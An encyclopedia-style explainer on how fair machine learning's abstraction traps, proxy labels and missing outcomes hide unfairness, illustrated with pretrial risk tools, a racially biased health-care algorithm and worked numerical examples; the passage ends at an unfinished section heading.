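# Abstraction traps in machine learning: how leaving out social context leads to unfair outcomes

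## Abstraction, learning tasks and the five traps

Abstraction traps are five ways in which an attempt to make a machine learning system fair can fail because its designers left out the social setting in which people use it. A machine learning system finds patterns in records of past cases and applies them to new ones. Banks use such systems to help decide on loans, employers to sort job applications, and courts to help decide who may go home before trial. During the 2010s, worry that these systems treat some groups worse than others led researchers to start the field of fair machine learning (fair-ML), which tries to build fairness into the software, usually as a mathematical property of a model. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argued in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that the field simplified its problems in a way that defeated its purpose. They named the traps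 framing, portability, formalism, ripple effect and solutionism.

### From a courtroom to a learning task

Programmers learn abstraction on about the first day of an introductory course. They learn to treat a system as a black box, described only by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. For example, to use a routine that sorts names, a programmer only needs to know that a list goes in and the same list comes out in alphabetical order. The programmer can ignore the method inside, where the names came from and what someone will do with the sorted list. Large programs would be close to impossible to write without abstraction, because it lets people build, test and replace each part separately.

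Machine learning also depends on abstraction. An algorithm that learns to separate yes from no can work on loan defaults, reoffending or bad hires because it receives each case as a row of numbers. Someone first has to turn the social problem into that form by defining a learning task, which consists of features (the facts about each case that the system receives), a label (the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict), a set of example cases, and a measure of error.

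Pretrial release in the United States is an example. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant, who is still legally innocent, can go home until trial, and on what conditions. Many courts give the judge a risk assessment, a tool that scores how likely a person is to miss a court date or have another bad outcome. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use one called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) statewide, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), an initiative that helps courts adopt the tool. The PSA is a fixed point system, much simpler than most machine learning models, but its makers derived it from past cases in a similar way, and the method is public.

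APPR's *How the PSA Works* lists the four features the PSA uses to predict failure to appear in court: a pending charge at the time of arrest, any prior conviction, a missed court date in the past two years, and an older missed court date. The score does not take into account whether the defendant has a job, a home or a family, though the judge may know all of this. A missed hearing counts as a failure to appear only if the court responds with a warrant or something similar, so the label records the court's reaction as well as the defendant's absence.

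Labels are often proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the ones that matter. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard case of tools that aim to predict crime but often learn from re-arrests. A group that the police arrest more readily then looks more criminal in the data. The choice of example cases also distorts the data. The PSA's makers gathered 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions, and APPR reports that they could use about half. In the others, the data were incomplete or the defendant had stayed in jail and so had no chance to skip a hearing. The examples therefore describe people whom judges had already been willing to release.

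The designer tries to minimize a measure of error, such as the share of predictions that turn out wrong. Mitchell and colleagues find three assumptions in this measure. The first is that one can judge each decision separately from the others. The second is that the same mistake harms everyone equally, so a week in jail counts as the same error whether the defendant loses a job or is barely affected. The third is that one can judge all the decisions in a single batch, without regard to how people adapt over time.

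The last step is to turn the prediction into a decision. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) uses x for a person's features and y for the label, with y = 1 for the bad outcome. The model computes a score s(x), which estimates the true risk r(x) = Pr(Y = 1 | X = x). The person is detained if s(x) ≥ t, where t is a chosen threshold, and released otherwise.

In real courts, the PSA converts its points to a scale from 1 to 6, each locality writes its own table matching scores to release conditions, and a judge makes the final decision. Research papers mostly leave this out and consider only two options, release or detain. Mitchell and colleagues list some of the missing options, such as text-message reminders, help with transport to court and money for childcare. A court could spread detention evenly across groups and still detain people who would have come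 to their hearing if they had been sent a text message.

### Counting mistakes by group

Most fairness measures in this field are calculated from a small table of right and wrong predictions. In an invented example, a tool scores 1,000 defendants and flags 300 as likely to miss court, and the court releases all 1,000.

| | Missed court | Appeared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 (true positives) | 180 (false positives) | 300 |
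| Not flagged | 80 (false negatives) | 620 (true negatives) | 700 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

A "positive" here is a case of the bad outcome because, as *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) explains, that outcome is the reason for doing the assessment. In *Fairness Definitions Explained*, Verma and Rubin (2018) instead count a good credit score as the positive, so a false positive is an applicant wrongly predicted to have good credit.

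The base rate, meaning the share of a group that has the outcome, is 200 in 1,000, or 20%. The 180 people whom the tool wrongly flagged yield three different figures, depending on what one divides by:

- The false positive rate is their share of everyone who should not have a flag, here the people who appeared: 180/800, or 22.5%.
- The false positive share is their share of the whole group: 180/1,000, or 18%.
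- The false discovery rate is their share of the people with a flag: 180/300, or 60%.

A fairness metric compares a number of this kind across groups, such as Black and white defendants. Statistical parity, the simplest metric, compares only the share of each group that the tool flags (30% in the table), whether or not the flags were right.

Choosing the denominator of an error rate also means choosing whose viewpoint to take. Mitchell and colleagues associate the false positive rate with the people being assessed. It shows whether one group is jailed more often than another among defendants who would have come to court anyway. The false discovery rate suits the decision-maker, who sees only that someone has been flagged and needs to know how far to trust the flag. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, city officials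 chose the false positive share for a model that screened welfare applications because they wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. When base rates differ between groups, equalizing one of these measures generally makes another unequal.

### Fair-ML in 2018

Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, reported that research on metrics like these had grown within about two years from a trickle of papers into a major subfield with its own conference. Most researchers took a one-off classification, fixed a few groups such as races, and asked for rough equality of some statistic across them. Chouldechova and Roth already saw limits in this approach. For example, several components that are each fair by some definition can combine into a system that satisfies no definition of fairness.

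Verma and Rubin collected about twenty definitions of fairness and tested one ordinary model, fitted to the records of 1,000 German loan applicants, against most of them. The model failed statistical parity because it predicted good credit for 81% of married or divorced men and 75% of married or divorced women. It met the definition that compares false discovery rates, which were nearly the same for the two groups, at 27% and 26%.

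*AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) presents a free IBM toolkit that collects the field's work, with more than 71 metrics and nine algorithms for reducing bias. Some of the algorithms alter the training data, some the training itself and some the finished predictions. The toolkit was meant to take users "from raw data to a fair model as easily as possible". Bellamy and colleagues warned that no single metric suits every context and that choosing one takes knowledge of the subject. Still, the phrase "a fair model" treats fairness as a property of the model, as the field had come to do by then.

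Corbett-Davies and Goel sorted the popular definitions of fairness into three families: ignore protected traits such as race, equalise error rates across groups, or make sure that a given score means the same risk in every group. They argued that all three were poor guides to equitable decisions, and that it is often better to estimate risk as accurately as possible and hold everyone to one threshold. They also worried about bad labels and settings where a single threshold fails, but they focused mostly on what to do with a score.

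According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), researchers still mostly test fairness methods on one dataset at a time, usually COMPAS (criminal defendants), Adult Income (census records) or German Credit.

### The category error

Five researchers from inside and outside fair-ML wrote the 2019 paper. Andrew Selbst, a legal scholar, and danah boyd, a social researcher, were both at Data & Society, a research institute in New York, and boyd was also at Microsoft Research. Sorelle Friedler of Haverford College and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of the University of Utah are computer scientists, and Janet Vertesi of Princeton is a sociologist. They presented the paper at the field's own conference in January 2019. Friedler and Venkatasubramanian had helped develop a 2015 method for removing bias from training data, which the paper cites as one example of the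 problem. The five criticize the field's general method but say that individual papers are mostly "excellent on their own terms".

Selbst and colleagues' central claim is that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as employment and criminal justice. A risk score is one component of such a system, alongside the police who make the arrest, the prosecutor, the judge and the law on bail. Calling the score fair by itself attributes to one component a property that only the whole system can have. Philosophers call this sort of mistake a category error, like asking what a number weighs. Selbst and colleagues also call it an abstraction error, because abstraction separates the component from the rest of the system.

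Taken strictly, this claim is probably too strong. People call exams unfair without confusion, and Mitchell and colleagues note that psychologists have studied the fairness of tests since the 1960s. But a weaker reading still supports the conclusion that measurements on the tool alone cannot establish whether defendants are treated fairly, because that also depends on how the court uses it. Mitchell and colleagues, whose own paper is largely a catalogue of metrics, roughly accept this when they write that the formalism has no meaning apart from the setting in which people build and use a model.

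Selbst and colleagues describe three ways to draw the boundary of a system, from narrow to wide. The narrowest, the algorithmic frame, contains only the model. The designer takes the features and labels as given and asks how well the model reproduces the labels, on old cases and on new ones of the same kind. Within this frame the designer cannot consider fairness, because that would require asking who the defendants were and whether "failure to appear" was a sensible label.

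The data frame also includes the features and labels, so designers can question them. They can add race to the records, compare false positive rates, or correct the data before training the model. Much fair-ML research used this frame, and Selbst and colleagues consider it progress over ordinary data science.

The third frame, the sociotechnical frame, also includes the people and institutions around the model. A sociotechnical system is technology together with the people, organisations and rules that make it work, which in the pretrial case include at least the judge. The designer now evaluates the decision to release or detain the defendant, rather than only the model's score. Selbst and colleagues ask only that the boundary include at least one social element, such as an institution or a human decision, and that designers state plainly where it lies. Including all of society would lose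 the benefit of abstraction.

### The five traps

Each trap is a different way of leaving out social context.

| Trap | The mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The designer fails to model the whole system that has to be fair. | A fairness guarantee covers a tool's scores, but the judge follows only some of them. |
| Portability | The designer moves a solution from one social setting to another without understanding how it may mislead or do harm there. | A model for picking good hires becomes the basis for scoring defendants. |
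| Formalism | The designer takes a formula for the full meaning of a concept such as fairness, which also depends on procedure and context and stays open to dispute. | Firing a worker because of race is illegal and firing the same worker for another reason may be legal, though the outcome is identical. |
| Ripple effect | The designer fails to understand how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the social system that receives it. | Judges who work with a score for dangerousness give less weight to rehabilitation. |
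| Solutionism | The designer overlooks the possibility that the best solution involves no technology. | A county commissions a risk score when it could adopt a policy of releasing people whom it charges with nonviolent crimes. |

The traps are connected. Computer scientists prize code that works anywhere, and Selbst and colleagues think this is one reason designers draw the frame so narrowly. Conversely, a designer who models the local judges, picks a definition of fairness to suit the local court and allows for local reactions ends up with a tool that fits nowhere else, which someone trained to value reusable code will see as a failure. The list of traps runs roughly from the model outwards, but the paper's checklist for designers suggests taking them in the opposite order, starting with whether to build anything.

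Selbst and colleagues say that they echo four writers who studied an earlier wave of artificial intelligence (AI) research and concluded that the way computer scientists produce knowledge hindered the field's social goals. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman showed in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) how people struggled with a photocopier whose help system assumed that users follow a plan. The users improvised, and the machine's sensors detected very little of what they did. The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Artificial Experts* (1990) that AI programs get by because the people around them supply the unspoken knowledge that the programs lack. Philip Agre, who had trained in AI, wrote in 1997 about how hard it was to reform a field whose researchers took ideas seriously only once someone could build them. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe did fieldwork among the builders of expert systems,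 programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement, and found that they left much of the social side of expert work out of their idea of knowledge.

*AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) applied the 2019 list to other branches of AI research, including AI safety, where it found some attention to ripple effects but only in a narrowly formal way. Amsterdam's guide for its own developers, *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), warns them about solutionism, portability and ripple effects, but uses the term "abstraction trap" only for the mistake of oversimplifying a problem and its context. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, by de Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025), shifts the focus from the designer's oversights to the political conditions that shape a design.

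## How leaving out context hides consequences

When designers set up a learning task, they leave out most of the data's context, including information about how the data arose and what happens after the prediction.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes a case that Human Rights Watch found in Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. The system calculated a claimant's monthly income from the wages received in a one-month window that began when the person filed the claim. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April therefore appeared to earn £2,000 a month, and received too little benefit in May. The £2,000 was an accurate record of deposits, but a model given only that total cannot distinguish this claimant from someone who earns £2,000 every month.

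Labels in a dataset often leave out how they were produced. In a column of arrests, a "1" can mean that the person committed the offence or that the police arrested the wrong person, and a "0" can mean that the person did nothing or that the police never caught them. Other people have no recorded outcome. An employer knows how the people it hired performed, but not how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

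The task definition leaves out what people do with the model's output and how that affects the person concerned. A flag on a benefit claim can lead to a letter, a home visit or a cancelled payment, or officials may ignore it, as judges sometimes do with risk scores. A late payment is a nuisance to someone with savings, but it can lead to eviction for someone who has none.

### What goes into a fairness metric

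Statistical parity, the false positive rate and the false discovery rate can all be computed from P(A, Y, Ŷ), the joint distribution of a person's group A, the recorded outcome Y and the prediction Ŷ. With two groups and yes-or-no outcomes and predictions, this distribution is a table of eight cells that gives the probability of each combination. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such measures oblivious because they take no account of the features, the formula behind the prediction or how that formula was developed.

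Harm depends on more than these three quantities. Let D be the decision that follows the prediction, S the person's situation, and h(D, S) the harm that results. The average harm to people in group a whom the tool wrongly flags is

E[h(D, S) | A = a, Y = 0, Ŷ = 1],

where E stands for an average. The joint distribution fixes how many people are in this cell of the table, but it says nothing about D or S. Two places can therefore share all eight numbers, and so score the same on every oblivious metric, including any that nobody has invented yet, while one does far more harm than the other.

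Two invented towns use the same tool to look for errors in benefit claims. Each has 100 long-term residents and 100 newcomers. In every group, the tool flags 20 people, 10 of them wrongly, and misses 5 it should have flagged. In Town 1, a flag brings a phone call. In Town 2, the benefits office stops payments for eight weeks while it investigates. In both towns, the long-term residents have enough savings to live on for eight weeks, and the newcomers have none.

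| | Town 1, residents | Town 1, newcomers | Town 2, residents | Town 2, newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate (10/85) | 11.8% | 11.8% | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| False positive share (10/100) | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| False discovery rate (10/20) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| What a flag brings | Phone call | Phone call | Eight weeks without benefits | Eight weeks without benefits |
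| Weeks with nothing to live on, all wrongly flagged people together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

An audit of the predictions would find no problem in either town. Retraining the model would do little for the newcomers in Town 2, because its errors already fall equally on the two groups, but it would help the newcomers a great deal if people continued to be paid during the investigation.

The office could record D and S and compare the harms directly. This would widen the boundary of the system, as Selbst and colleagues recommend. But someone would have to collect those facts, because the model doesn't require them.

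### One distribution, two histories

The towns differ in what happens after a prediction, and Hardt and colleagues proved a similar result for differences in what happens before one. Their example uses equalized odds, a metric they proposed in the same paper, which requires every group to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. Here Y = 1 is the good outcome, such as repaying a loan.

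In a profiling case, a lender's most accurate score combines an applicant's financial record with the applicant's group, or with something that reveals the group, such as a great-great-grandfather's profession. In a wealth case, repayment depends only on wealth, the score uses only wealth, and some groups are wealthier than others. Many people who would object to the profiling score would accept the wealth score, or at least object to it for other reasons.

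Hardt and colleagues chose numbers that make the two cases match exactly. They code A and Y as +1 or −1, put half the population in each group, and set

Pr(Y = y | A = a) = 1/(1 + e^(−2ay)),

so that about 88% of one group repay and about 12% of the other. In the profiling case, the financial record is Y plus random noise from a standard bell curve, and the best score is R = A + financial record. In the wealth case, wealth within group a follows a blend of two bell curves, centred on a + 1 and a − 1. Their weights equal the shares of that group who repay and default in the profiling case. The chance of outcome y at wealth x is 1/(1 + e^(−2yx)), and the best score is simply R = wealth.

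The profiling score equals A + Y + noise. Within group a, it centres on a + 1 for people who repay and a − 1 for people who default, which is the same blend that describes wealth. The chance of repayment at a given score r is also the same in both cases. Bayes' rule multiplies e^(ay), from the group's repayment rate, by e^(y(r − a)), from the bell curve. The terms in a cancel, leaving e^(yr), which gives the same formula as in the wealth case. Group, outcome and score therefore have the same joint distribution in both cases, so no oblivious test can tell them apart.

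Both scores fail equalized odds, and both can be corrected by subtracting A from the score. In the profiling case, this leaves the financial record and ends the profiling. In the wealth case, it gives an applicant from the richer group a lower score than an equally wealthy applicant from the poorer group. Hardt and colleagues describe this as a form of "corrective discrimination". A lender could defend it but, unlike ending the profiling, it would require an argument about why the groups differ in wealth.

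Even an auditor who sees all the features cannot tell which history produced the constructed data. In that data, wealth equals the group code plus the financial record, which is consistent with both histories. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus give a simpler case in a 2020 article, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. Data on work visas may look the same whether or not officials took the applicant's religion into account. To find out whether they did, Kusner and Loftus recommend running experiments and drawing on the knowledge of people who study the institution.

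Hardt and colleagues still had a practical reason for using oblivious measures. Companies often keep their formulas secret, so outsiders have only scores and outcomes to work with. The researchers recommend the metric for finding problems that deserve a closer look, and warn that neither passing nor failing it proves whether a system is fair.

### Cost as a proxy for need

So far Y has been the outcome that matters. When Y is only a proxy for that outcome, every metric that uses it has the proxy's faults. The best-documented case comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial tool that helps health systems choose patients for care management programmes, which offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this class to about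 200 million people a year. The health systems assumed that patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and the tool's makers used future cost of care as the label for need.

This team had the commercial tool's inputs, its scores and data on the patients' later health, which researchers rarely get to see. The main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

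Obermeyer and colleagues compared how ill Black and white patients with the same score were. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients.

On average across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active illnesses than white patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540). They also made fewer outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the gap to unequal access to care, which means the health system spends less on a Black patient than on an equally ill white patient. One reason they give, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, is that race and income are correlated.

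Judged by its own label, the tool worked. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later study that reuses the case, notes that costs were predicted equally well for Black and white patients. A standard fairness test, calibration, asks whether people with the same score R have the same average outcome in each group:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white].

The tool roughly passes the test when Y is cost but fails badly when Y is illness. Both tests use the same formula and scores, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of label.

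Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. These figures are almost certainly the Black share of the patients selected, not the share of all Black patients who would get help. Black patients made up 18.2% of the programme, and Jacobs and Wallach also read the result this way. The 46.5% was calculated from past records, not observed in a hospital that changed its practice.

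The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Together they tried a label that combined predicted cost with predicted chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. Comparing labels doesn't always require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the data available, to choose among total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions.

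### Arrest as a proxy for crime

A hospital can check costs against diagnoses and blood tests, but a court can't check arrests in a similar way because nobody keeps a record of who actually commits crimes.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that giving a model more information can make it worse when it is trained on a proxy label, such as arrests in place of crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, and where people live has little effect on whether they offend. The person in that neighbourhood has probably offended less, because heavier policing makes each offence more likely to lead to an arrest. A model that uses the neighbourhood will correctly predict more arrests for that person. A court that reads the prediction as a forecast of crime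 will wrongly rank that person as the more likely to offend.

From this, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a rule for leaving a feature out. Dropping a feature improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people who are alike on the other features, that feature goes up with the proxy but down with the true outcome, or the reverse. The proof assumes that the prediction is linear in that feature. Analysts can calculate the feature's correlation with arrests, but they have to make an assumption about its correlation with crime. The researchers tested the idea on 25,918 real felony cases from one US county, but they had to simulate the offending. Ordinary testing would not reveal the problem, because adding the neighbourhood makes the model better at predicting arrests.

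Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, bring the gap between arrest and crime to a long-running dispute about COMPAS. This commercial tool gives defendants a score from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending, which its maker defines as a new offence within two years and which in practice means a new arrest. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai wanted to know whether race itself raises the score. They compared Black defendants with other defendants who were otherwise similar, using 60,789 records and three methods:

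- Weighting gives more weight to people of a kind that is scarce in one group, until the groups have similar characteristics overall.
- Matching looks for similar people in the two groups and discards those who have no counterpart.
- A causal forest builds many decision trees that sort people into small sets with similar characteristics, and compares scores within each set.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai interpret the estimates, which range from 12% to 19%, as the amount by which being Black raises the average score. This interpretation holds only if people in the two groups who match on the recorded characteristics differ in nothing else that affects the score, and if each group contains enough people who resemble members of the other. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai leave these assumptions mostly unstated, and the first is doubtful. They say that the analysis controls for criminal history and socioeconomic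 status, but their list of variables includes neither. It does include age, sex, marital status, and legal and custody status.

Whether the comparison accounts for prior arrests matters because COMPAS uses criminal history, and critics of earlier studies argue that Black defendants score higher partly because they have more prior arrests. If the comparison ignores prior arrests, the 12% to 19% gap includes the effect of that difference. COMPAS could still be unfair, since prior arrests reflect policing just as new ones do. But it is safer to read the estimates as a gap between people who are similar on a short list of facts than as the effect of race with everything else equal.

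Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also report that a standard model amplifies the bias in its training data. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be rated high risk in the records, and 2.66 times as likely in the predictions of a model trained on those records. However, the model was trained to predict COMPAS scores, so the test shows what happens when a second model imitates COMPAS and cannot show how much bias COMPAS added to the arrest data. The article also gives two cut-offs for "high risk", a score of 6 in the main text and 5 in an appendix.

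When Cofone and Khern-am-nuai required a model to rate equal shares of each group as high risk, its accuracy fell from 76% to 53% for Black people and from 82% to 78% for others. They argue that this accuracy measures how well the model predicts arrests, which differ from crimes. In survey data that they cite, Black people make up 29% of drug arrests but only about 12.5% of illegal drug users. Some of the lost accuracy is therefore a lost ability to predict whom the police will arrest, which courts do not need. Many writers instead treat such a loss as a tradeoff for fairness, in which people whom a court should have detained go on to commit crimes.

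This is a good reason not to equate lost accuracy with lost safety, but it does not show that safety is unaffected. Without a record of offending, nobody can tell whether a fairness constraint corrects for biased policing by the right amount, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that it could correct too much or too little. They also say that the racial gap in arrests is worse for drug possession than for some other crimes, so the drug figures may overstate the problem for other crimes.

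### Outcomes that nobody saw

Even when a label measures the right thing, it is missing for some people, often because of an earlier decision about them. The makers of the Public Safety Assessment could learn only from defendants judges had released, and a benefits office finds fraud only where it investigates. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose 100 defendants look identical in the court's records. Half have relatives in the courtroom who promise to bring them back. Of these defendants, 10% would miss their hearing, compared with 40% of the other half, so the true risk for all 100 is 25%. A judge who notices the relatives releases 40 defendants with relatives present and 10 without. Four from each group miss court, so the records show 8 failures among 50 releases, or 16%. A tool that learns from these records will underestimate the risk for the full 100.

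Now suppose another group has the same mix of defendants, but judges release all of them. The records for that group show the true 25%. The tool will rate people in this group as more dangerous only because judges were more lenient with them.

Analysts can also distort results by counting a missing outcome as a good one. Suppose an east and a west district each have 1,000 benefit claimants, 50 of whom are cheating. Investigators check 400 people at random in the east and find 20 cheats, then check 100 at random in the west and find 5. If the office treats everyone it did not check as honest, fraud looks four times as common in the east, at 2% against 0.5%. Counting only the people it checked gives 5% in both districts, but this works only because the checks were random. When investigators follow up tips and suspicions instead, the people they check are not a random sample, so this method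 can't be relied on.

Missing outcomes also affect fairness metrics. If a court detains a defendant because they were wrongly flagged as unlikely to return, it never learns that they would have come back. The count of false positives therefore leaves out the people the mistake hurt most.

### Testing whether a proxy fits

Jacobs and Wallach argue that designers could catch many bad proxies with methods that social scientists have long used. They call the thing that matters, such as need or risk, a construct. Designers can't observe a construct directly, so they have to infer it from what they can observe, which always requires assumptions. Jacobs and Wallach think many harms arise because computer scientists treat the measurement as if it were the construct.

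Measurement errors are sometimes harmless. If someone measures a person's height many times with a ruler, the errors are small and average out. On dating websites, however, men and women both exaggerate their height, and men do so more often and by more. This error depends on gender, so more data will not remove it.

Jacobs and Wallach first ask whether a measure is reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when what it measures has not changed. They cite a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model that rated teachers by their students' test results. They then list seven kinds of validity.

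| Validity | Question | Example from Jacobs and Wallach |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | COMPAS scores probably do, since the tool draws on theories of crime. |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Arrests include innocent people and leave out undetected crimes. |
| Convergent | Does it agree with measures that have already passed such tests? | A teacher with excellent reviews from parents and colleagues received a low score. |
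| Discriminant | Does it pick up some other construct by accident? | Only 18% of patients selected for extra care were Black, although Black Americans have worse health on average. |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? | Black and white patients with the same predicted costs differed in health. |
| Hypothesis | Do the results fit what researchers know about the construct? | Low income mostly goes with poor health, as low social status does, but students from wealthy families are an exception. |
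| Consequential | What happens when people use the measure? | Schools that depended on test-based scores encouraged teaching to the test. |

Some of these tests are much weaker than others. Cost would pass a face validity check, since sick people do cost more to treat. Convergent validity can mislead, because COMPAS scores would agree with those of any other tool that learned from arrests. The comparison that revealed the health tool's flaw was a test of predictive validity, and it worked because the researchers had diagnoses and split the results by race.

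*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* objects that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a label. The objection holds if the person checking asks only whether cost is a good measure of how much care people use, which it is. Jacobs and Wallach ask whether it measures how much care people need, and by that standard cost fails several of their tests. The tests are therefore only as good as the designer's statement of what the label is meant to measure. When arrests are the proxy, the tests can show that it is faulty but not by how much, because the true outcome is missing from the data.

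*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses the method outside fairness, to examine language models that grade the output of other AI systems. The grade is again a proxy for quality.

### When leaving something out does no harm

Every model omits something, so it is no criticism of a model merely to name a fact that it lacks. The critic also has to show that restoring the fact would change the judgement. What this requires depends on the kind of omission:

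- Leaving out the decision and the person's situation does not distort a comparison between groups if people with the same outcome and prediction suffer the same average harm in every group, that is, if E[h(D, S) | A, Y, Ŷ] = E[h(D, S) | Y, Ŷ]. The phone calls in Town 1 roughly meet this condition, and the stopped payments in Town 2 do not.
- Using a proxy is fairly safe if it differs from the true outcome only by random noise that is unrelated to anything else. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that in this case more information generally does improve predictions of the true outcome.
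- Missing outcomes do not distort the estimated risk if, among people with the same features, those whose outcome is on record resemble the rest: Pr(Y = 1 | X, recorded) = Pr(Y = 1 | X). Random checks meet this condition, and releases by an observant judge usually do not.
- The history of the data can stay out if every history that fits the data would lead to the same judgement. The profiling and wealth cases fail here.

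The training data alone cannot show whether these conditions hold, because each involves something missing from the data. Outside evidence is sometimes cheap to collect. For example, a benefits office could check a few hundred claims at random, or ask claimants how long they could manage without a payment.

An omission can also be harmless for one purpose and serious for another. A defendant's job may add nothing to the Public Safety Assessment's forecast of who will come to court once the tool has counted convictions and missed hearings, but a judge deciding whether to hold the defendant for a week still needs to know about it.

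## The framing trap: a fair score and an unfair decision

Selbst and colleagues use pretrial release to explain the framing trap, in which a designer tests fairness on only part of the system that has to be fair. A risk assessment tool produces a score, often with a recommendation, but the court decides whether to release the defendant on a promise to return, set bail or order detention. A fairness guarantee for the scores applies to these decisions only if judges use the scores as the designer assumed.

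Even the judge's decision does not always determine who is jailed. *Who decides?* (Camner McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in Fayette County, Kentucky, in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which the man could not pay, so he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Suppose a court sets bail for 25% of the defendants in each of two groups, and 40% of those given bail in the first group and 60% in the second cannot pay. Then 10% of the first group and 15% of the second stay in jail, although the court set bail equally often for both.

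### How overrides undo a guarantee

The makers of a tool might promise that the racial gap in treatment will stay below some percentage if a court uses their cut-offs for low, medium and high risk. Suppose the tool recommends detention for 30% of each of two groups, so the gap is zero. The judge detains everyone the tool recommends detaining, but also detains 5% of the people it recommends releasing in group 1 and 15% in group 2.

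The effect on false positives depends on which extra people the judge detains. In this example, each group has 1,000 members, and the results for each group match those of the invented tool in the first section, which flags 120 of the 200 people who would miss court and 180 of the 800 who would appear. The judge picks the extra people at random from those without a flag.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
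| Tool recommends detention | 30% | 30% |
| Judge detains against a recommendation to release | 5% of 70% = 3.5% | 15% of 70% = 10.5% |
| Court detains in total | 33.5% | 40.5% |
| False positive rate of the tool | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| False positive rate of the court | 26.4% | 34.1% |

The tool passes two fairness tests, and the court fails both. In general, let p be the share of a group for whom the tool recommends detention, u the share of those recommendations that the judge overrides, and v the share of recommendations to release that the judge overrides. The court's detention rate is

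p(1 − u) + (1 − p)v.

A designer who looks only at the tool's output knows p but not u or v. If p is the same in both groups, their detention rates match only when the group differences in the two kinds of override cancel out: (1 − p)(v₂ − v₁) = p(u₂ − u₁).

Overrides can also close a gap between groups. If the tool recommends detention for 30% of one group and 40% of the other, a judge can bring both detention rates to 30% by releasing a quarter of the people flagged in the second group and otherwise following the tool.

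A judge can detain two groups at different rates even when applying one rule to everyone. Suppose the tool rates 30% of each group as high risk, but rates 20% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 as medium risk. The designer checked the high-risk cut-off and found no gap between the groups. A cautious judge who detains everyone at medium risk or above will detain 50% of group 1 and 70% of group 2. Selbst and colleagues call this a shifted threshold and say that it leaves a much weaker guarantee of fairness. They add that the guarantee may have no validity if the judge's overrides are biased towards certain kinds of case.

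A court can still guarantee a weaker limit on the gap between two groups' detention rates if it knows how often its judges depart from the tool's recommendations. If a judge departs from them in at most a share e of each group's cases, each group's detention rate stays within e of the rate the tool recommended, so the gap can grow by at most 2e. In the Wisconsin trial described below, a judge who had seen the tool's recommendation departed from it in 24.5% of cases. If that rate held in both groups, a guarantee of no gap would become a guarantee of a gap no larger than 49 percentage points, which is almost useless.

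Selbst and colleagues mention three ways judges may respond to scores. Some may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Others may deviate from the tool in biased ways, or ignore it. Complete automation bias would preserve the guarantee, because u and v would both be zero, but it would also preserve all the tool's mistakes. If a judge ignores the tool, the guarantee is irrelevant.

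A court buys the tool to change what happens to defendants, so the designer's promise is useful only to the extent that its condition is realistic. A designer could reply, with sound logic, that the promise was conditional from the start and that a court which breaks the condition has no grounds for complaint, but this doesn't make the condition more realistic.

### Kentucky and Virginia

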